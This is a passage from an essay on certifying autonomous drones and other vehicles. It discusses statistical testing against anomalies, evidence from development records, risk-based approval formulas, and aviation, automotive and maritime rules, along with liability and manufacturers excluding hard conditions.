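One reply is that software doesn't need a short test. Simulators can put it through thousands of emergencies, including the same one with slightly different winds, heights and lighting. It doesn't get tired or nervous, and the copy that passes the test is the copy that flies. A pilot who performs well on the day may be rusty two years later. (A software update weakens this advantage, since the new version hasn't passed anything. The regulator would have to decide which changes require a new test.)

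More testing helps only if developers can't tune their software to the test. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers use the same evaluation during design to find weaknesses. This is good engineering, but repeated attempts can let an inadequate version pass by chance. Suppose a regulator requires at least 99 successes in 100 simulated missions. A version with a true success rate of 95% has about a 4% chance of passing. If a developer tries 50 such versions and submits the one with the best result, the chance that at least one passes is about 85%. Developers can run as many trials as they like, provided the final test uses new scenarios and its result counts, pass or fail.

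Perez and colleagues propose a tester with no ties to any vendor. They took the idea from the offshore industry, where test results go to classification societies, which set and check standards for ships. An independent tester could keep the final scenarios secret and report every attempt.

Even thousands of tests can't cover a situation that no tester has imagined. A pilot who has never seen a canopy on a beach will probably recognise one anyway, but nobody can assume the software will. The objection is right on this point, so approval can't rest on test results alone.

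### Evidence about how the system was built

Perez and colleagues argue for judging software only by its behaviour, just as an examiner assesses a pilot's performance and not their neurology. An advantage of this approach is that the regulator doesn't need to be an expert in each technical method.

Certifying a program is less like licensing a pilot than it seems. An examiner doesn't need to study how a candidate's brain works, because it is much like the brains of thousands of pilots whose records are known. A new program has no such comparison group, so a regulator has more reason to examine its internal workings.

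Suppose two drones have landing networks that each succeed in 999 of 1,000 simulated landings. One team trained its network on photographs of beaches in every season, searched for unusual scenes and added a laser to check the camera. The other team used photographs from a single summer and no second sensor. The first drone is more likely to cope with the canopy, but an assessor could tell this only from the development records and the design, because the test scores are the same.

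The reasons for an action can matter too. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* compares a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because this seems the best way to avoid an accident. A drone might land in a suitable field only because it underestimated its battery charge, and the same error could make it abandon its next flight while over a town. A tester who can read the drone's estimates as well as its position would catch the error.

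Evidence about development is also limited, because careful teams still make mistakes. It rarely supports a failure rate such as "once in 1,000 anomalies", and a manufacturer can produce a lot of paperwork without making a safe aircraft. Tests are better evidence of how often the software handles listed anomalies, while design records are more useful for judging whether the list is good enough and what the aircraft can fall back on when it isn't.

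### Weighing probability against consequence

Once the evidence is in, the regulator has to decide. Perez and colleagues base the decision on two things: the probability of meeting the requirements, and the consequences of not meeting them. An invented rule illustrates how the two combine. Let P be the probability that a mission stays within the safety limit, L the loss if it doesn't, and C the cost of refusing the mission, such as a delivery that people have to do without. The regulator approves if

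(1 − P) · L < C

If L is 100 and C is 1, P must be above 0.99. If L is only 10, because the aircraft flies where a crash would do less damage, P must be above 0.90. The units don't matter as long as L and C use the same ones.

The difference greatly affects how many test missions are needed. With the Bayesian estimate from the simulation method, P exceeds 0.99 after 99 missions without a failure, and 0.90 after nine.

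The rule also helps explain why Perez and colleagues would accept a lower probability for search and rescue at sea. A crash there is less likely to hurt a bystander, which lowers L, and refusing the mission may leave someone in the water, which raises C. If L is 10 and C is 5, any P above 0.5 is enough.

However, the formula lets a sufficiently valuable mission justify almost any danger. If L is 100 and C is 20, P only has to exceed 0.80, so the regulator could approve an aircraft that breaches the safety limit on nearly one flight in five. A minimum acceptable level of safety prevents this if it sets a maximum probability of a breach that applies however valuable the mission is. The regulator can then use the formula to choose among operations that stay below that maximum.

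Averaging normal and anomalous missions into one P also hides how much P depends on the frequency of anomalies. Suppose a drone has an anomaly on one flight in 100, mishandles 40% of them, and never breaches the limit otherwise. Then P is 0.996, and the drone passes when L is 100 and C is 1. If it moves to a dustier region where anomalies occur on one flight in 20, P falls to 0.98 and it should fail. A regulator with separate figures for how often anomalies occur and how often the drone mishandles them can easily recalculate P for the new region, but a regulator with only the figure of 0.996 would have to estimate P from scratch.

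A regulator can reverse a refusal after further testing. Suppose a drone is equally likely to be a good one, which breaches the limit on 0.1% of missions, or a bad one, which breaches it on 3%. With L at 100, approving the drone has an expected loss of 1.55, so refusing it, at a loss of 1, is better. A test that revealed which drone it was would let the regulator approve the good one, at an expected loss of 0.1, and refuse the bad one, which would reduce the average loss to 0.55. Such a test is therefore worth up to 0.45 per planned mission, and injecting anomalies is the most likely way to tell the two drones apart.

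### Continuing and landing under aircraft rules

Some current rules separate continuing from aborting. EASA's special condition for small vertical take-off aircraft, issued in 2019 and revised in 2024, has two categories. Aircraft that carry paying passengers or fly over congested areas belong to the Enhanced category. After a failure, they must be capable of *continued safe flight and landing*, which means reaching a proper landing site without exceptional skill from the pilot. Aircraft in the Basic category need only be capable of a *controlled emergency landing*. The pilot must still be able to choose the direction and area of touchdown, and the aircraft must reasonably protect the people on board, but it may be damaged.

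The stricter category still allows landing somewhere other than the destination, but the aircraft cannot rely on whatever ground happens to be below. This suits a city, where there may be no empty ground.

Meeting the stricter requirement takes spare power. Suppose an aircraft hovers on eight rotors, one fails, and the software switches off the opposite rotor to keep the aircraft balanced. Each of the remaining six must produce a third more thrust. In an ideal hover, a rotor's power is proportional to its thrust raised to the exponent 1.5, so the six together use about 15% more power than the eight did. The aircraft therefore needs stronger motors and enough battery charge to reach a landing site while drawing that extra power.

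Both of EASA's categories assume a pilot is in charge. Without one, the requirement that "the pilot can choose where to touch down" would have to become a requirement that the software chooses a good place. It is much harder to show that software will do this than to show that the controls still work.

The FAA has gone further with small drones, certifying some designs largely through flight tests, starting with the Matternet M2 delivery drone in 2022. Its criteria separate evidence about normal conditions from evidence about anomalous ones. The manufacturer must fly the drone for many hours across the approved conditions without a crash, a loss of control or an emergency landing outside the planned recovery area. Even if those flights go perfectly, it must also deliberately cause probable failures, such as a lost radio link or a propulsion fault, and show that the drone stays under control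 and within its permitted area. Because these tests cover only probable failures, they may miss a rare but deadly one.

Rules for routine flights beyond the operator's sight are less settled. Most commercial drones in the United States need an individual waiver for such flights, according to *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington research institute CSIS. The FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025) instead proposes standing rules for low-altitude operations, known as Part 108. These rules would be performance-based, setting results for operators and manufacturers to achieve without prescribing a technology.

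In late 2026 these rules were not yet final. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* gives 7 December as the legal deadline and reports that the final version had been under White House review since 10 July. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* quotes a senior transport official as saying the final version would closely follow what was already public.

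The proposal would change which encounters count as normal by requiring a crewed aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position to give way to a drone in some circumstances. The exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports, and flights in busy controlled airspace or over the most densely populated areas. Where the rule applied, it would be anomalous for the crewed aircraft's pilot not to give way, perhaps because a small drone is hard to see. A test of robust autonomy should include that case, since having the right of way doesn't prevent a collision.

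### Handing over in cars and ships

UN Regulation No. 157 covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver does something else. It distinguishes planned events, such as the motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as roadworks or a missing lane marking. Both require the system to request that the driver take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the car starts a minimal risk manoeuvre, normally no sooner than ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, the car travels about 360 metres in that time. After a severe failure, the system may start the manoeuvre immediately.

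The regulation also sets a boundary for one kind of emergency, in which a slower vehicle cuts in. Provided that the other vehicle holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for long enough, the car must avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than

v / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the difference in speed in metres a second. If the difference is 10 metres a second, the threshold is about 1.2 seconds, or a gap of 12 metres. At 20 metres a second it is about 2 seconds, or 40 metres. The manufacturer can't decide that a cut-in at 15 metres with the smaller speed difference is too hard, because the regulator has already put it on the list of cases the car must handle.

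Regulation No. 157 still relies on a person who can take over. For automated driving more generally, UN guidelines sort test scenarios into nominal, critical and failure scenarios. Critical scenarios include another driver's sudden mistake, while failure scenarios involve a fault in the car itself. This grouping resembles the division between uncertain surroundings and broken parts, and good results in one group don't count toward another. In January 2026, a UN working party backed a draft regulation for automated driving systems and submitted it for a vote in June.

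Ships have longer to respond, but help may be much further away. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, has been writing a code for autonomous cargo ships. Its drafts use an *operational envelope*, the conditions in which the ship is designed to operate, and *fallback states*, which the ship enters when it can't stay within the envelope. A fallback state might mean anchoring or holding position, depending on where the ship is. IMO planned to adopt a voluntary version of the code in May 2026 and have a mandatory one take effect on 1 January 2032. The voluntary period should give regulators some experience of real fallbacks before the code becomes binding.

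### Learned software in aircraft

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning requires developers to specify an operational design domain for the learned component, in addition to the conditions for the whole aircraft. For a neural network used for landing, this domain could include the heights, lighting and types of ground for which it has enough training data. The system should monitor whether its inputs are still inside the domain and alert its users when they are not. In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that build on this guidance.

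The 2024 guidance covers only AI that assists people or works with them. A fully autonomous aircraft has nobody in charge, so an alert to a person isn't much use. The alert would have to trigger a response that the manufacturer has tested. The monitor could also miss a scene like the festival canopy.

The Law Commission of England and Wales (2026), in *Aviation Autonomy*, considers the British certification framework sufficient for less advanced AI. It says more advanced kinds may require changes, but regulators aren't likely to approve those for at least a decade. International rules are also covering less autonomous aircraft first. Airworthiness standards for remotely piloted aircraft apply from 26 November 2026, but there is still no equivalent for aircraft that no pilot can override.

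### Who answers when no pilot can intervene

The Law Commission, an official body that recommends changes to the law, counts a responsible person who can intervene during the flight as a remote pilot, even if the aircraft flies itself and that person is watching several other aircraft. A flight is autonomous only if no remote pilot can intervene. The Commission recommends keeping this definition because it always makes clear whether a pilot is responsible.

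A clear legal distinction can be hard to apply in flight. If a drone loses its radio link halfway through a delivery, for example, the remote pilot can no longer intervene. The Commission recommends that if regulators permit planned switches between remotely piloted and autonomous flight, they should state who is responsible before, during and after the switch. Responsibility should be equally clear when the link is lost unexpectedly, especially since an anomaly is the most likely cause.

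When there is no pilot, the Commission thinks responsibility should broadly move to the operator. The operator would remain legally responsible for the flight's safety but could delegate practical tasks, perhaps to a "flight supervisor" who does checks before take-off but can't change the flight. The Commission doesn't formally recommend all of this, because too much about future operations is uncertain.

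For some drone operations, British rules require the operator to allocate the pilot's duties when there is no pilot. The Commission thinks this would be difficult because nobody could carry them out. It recommends requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can perform those duties itself. Among other things, the aircraft would have to avoid "any risk of collision" with crewed aircraft and discontinue a flight when continuing "may pose a risk" to people, other aircraft, animals, the environment or property.

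This moves the pilot's duties into the product, consistent with the argument for separate testing. But while a pilot knows that the wording means an unreasonable risk, software that followed it literally would never take off, because every flight poses some risk. The wording also doesn't require a comparison between continuing and discontinuing the mission. For the drone that had to choose between the sea and the town, discontinuing was about 21 times more dangerous. Before an engineer could test this requirement, a regulator would have to add a limit on risk and an instruction to compare the available responses.

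British law already applies *strict liability* when an aircraft injures someone on the ground, so the owner or long-term lessee pays even without being at fault. The Commission expects this to keep working for autonomous aircraft. Strict liability could also improve the choice between continuing and aborting, because an operator who has to pay for injuries has a financial reason to keep a damaged drone away from a town. The usual mission abort policies leave out this incentive. Insurance weakens it if the premium doesn't depend on the route.

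Claims against manufacturers are less clear. The Commission expects more litigation against them as automation increases, and says that the law on defective products needs a wider review in light of AI, which a separate project began in 2025. The Commission also recommends mandatory flight data recorders for autonomous drones and passenger aircraft. These would help investigators establish what went wrong, and regulators could use them to check how often real anomalies occur and how the software responds. For that purpose, the recorder should store the software's assessment of the situation as well as the aircraft's path.

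Ships may keep a person involved for longer. IMO's drafts require a human master to be responsible for every autonomous ship, though the master may be ashore. This requirement doesn't ensure that the master could do anything useful if the communications link fails in a storm.

### Leaving the hard cases out

A sharp boundary between design conditions and everything else lets developers avoid difficult tests. If a drone performs badly in strong wind, its maker can declare strong wind outside the design conditions. For the surf aircraft, dropping the 20-knot wind from the calculation would raise the measure for horizontal position from 0.76 to 0.85 without any change to the aircraft. A manufacturer may also hope to avoid legal responsibility by blaming the operator for anything that happens outside the stated conditions.

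Excluding a condition can reduce the real risk. If the surf aircraft actually stays on the ground in strong wind, people on the beach are safer, although the operator loses about 27% of its flying time in the example. A problem remains if the wind rises after take-off, because the aircraft is then outside its design conditions and still above the beach.

A regulator can deal with this by requiring the developer to show, for each exclusion, how often flights cross the boundary, how the aircraft detects the crossing, and that it then reaches a safe state with an acceptable risk. Suppose the wind exceeds the limit during one flight in 50, and the drone fails to land safely in one of every 100 such cases. The exclusion then contributes one breach in 5,000 flights, and the developer would include that figure in the application with the others. The drafts for ships follow the same idea, since leaving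 the operational envelope triggers the fallback.

Regulators can also define the minimum conditions themselves, as the UN regulation does with its formula for vehicles that cut in. A drone that delivers to a coastal town should have to handle the winds that are common there. Otherwise, a developer could get approval for calm, sunny days and pressure the operator to fly on all other days.

Some exclusions can't work because the aircraft has no way to tell when they apply. "No unusual structures on the beach" would exclude the festival canopy, but a drone that mistakes the canopy for sand will carry on as though it were within its design conditions. Costello's work on sensors suggests a better way to write such limits. He simulated 729 combinations of radar and infrared sensor errors to find an objective measure of when an aircraft has enough information about its surroundings to make a sound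 decision. If a drone can estimate its own sensor errors in flight, it can check a limit based on them. If it can't detect a condition, the regulator should assume the drone will encounter that condition and test the drone accordingly.
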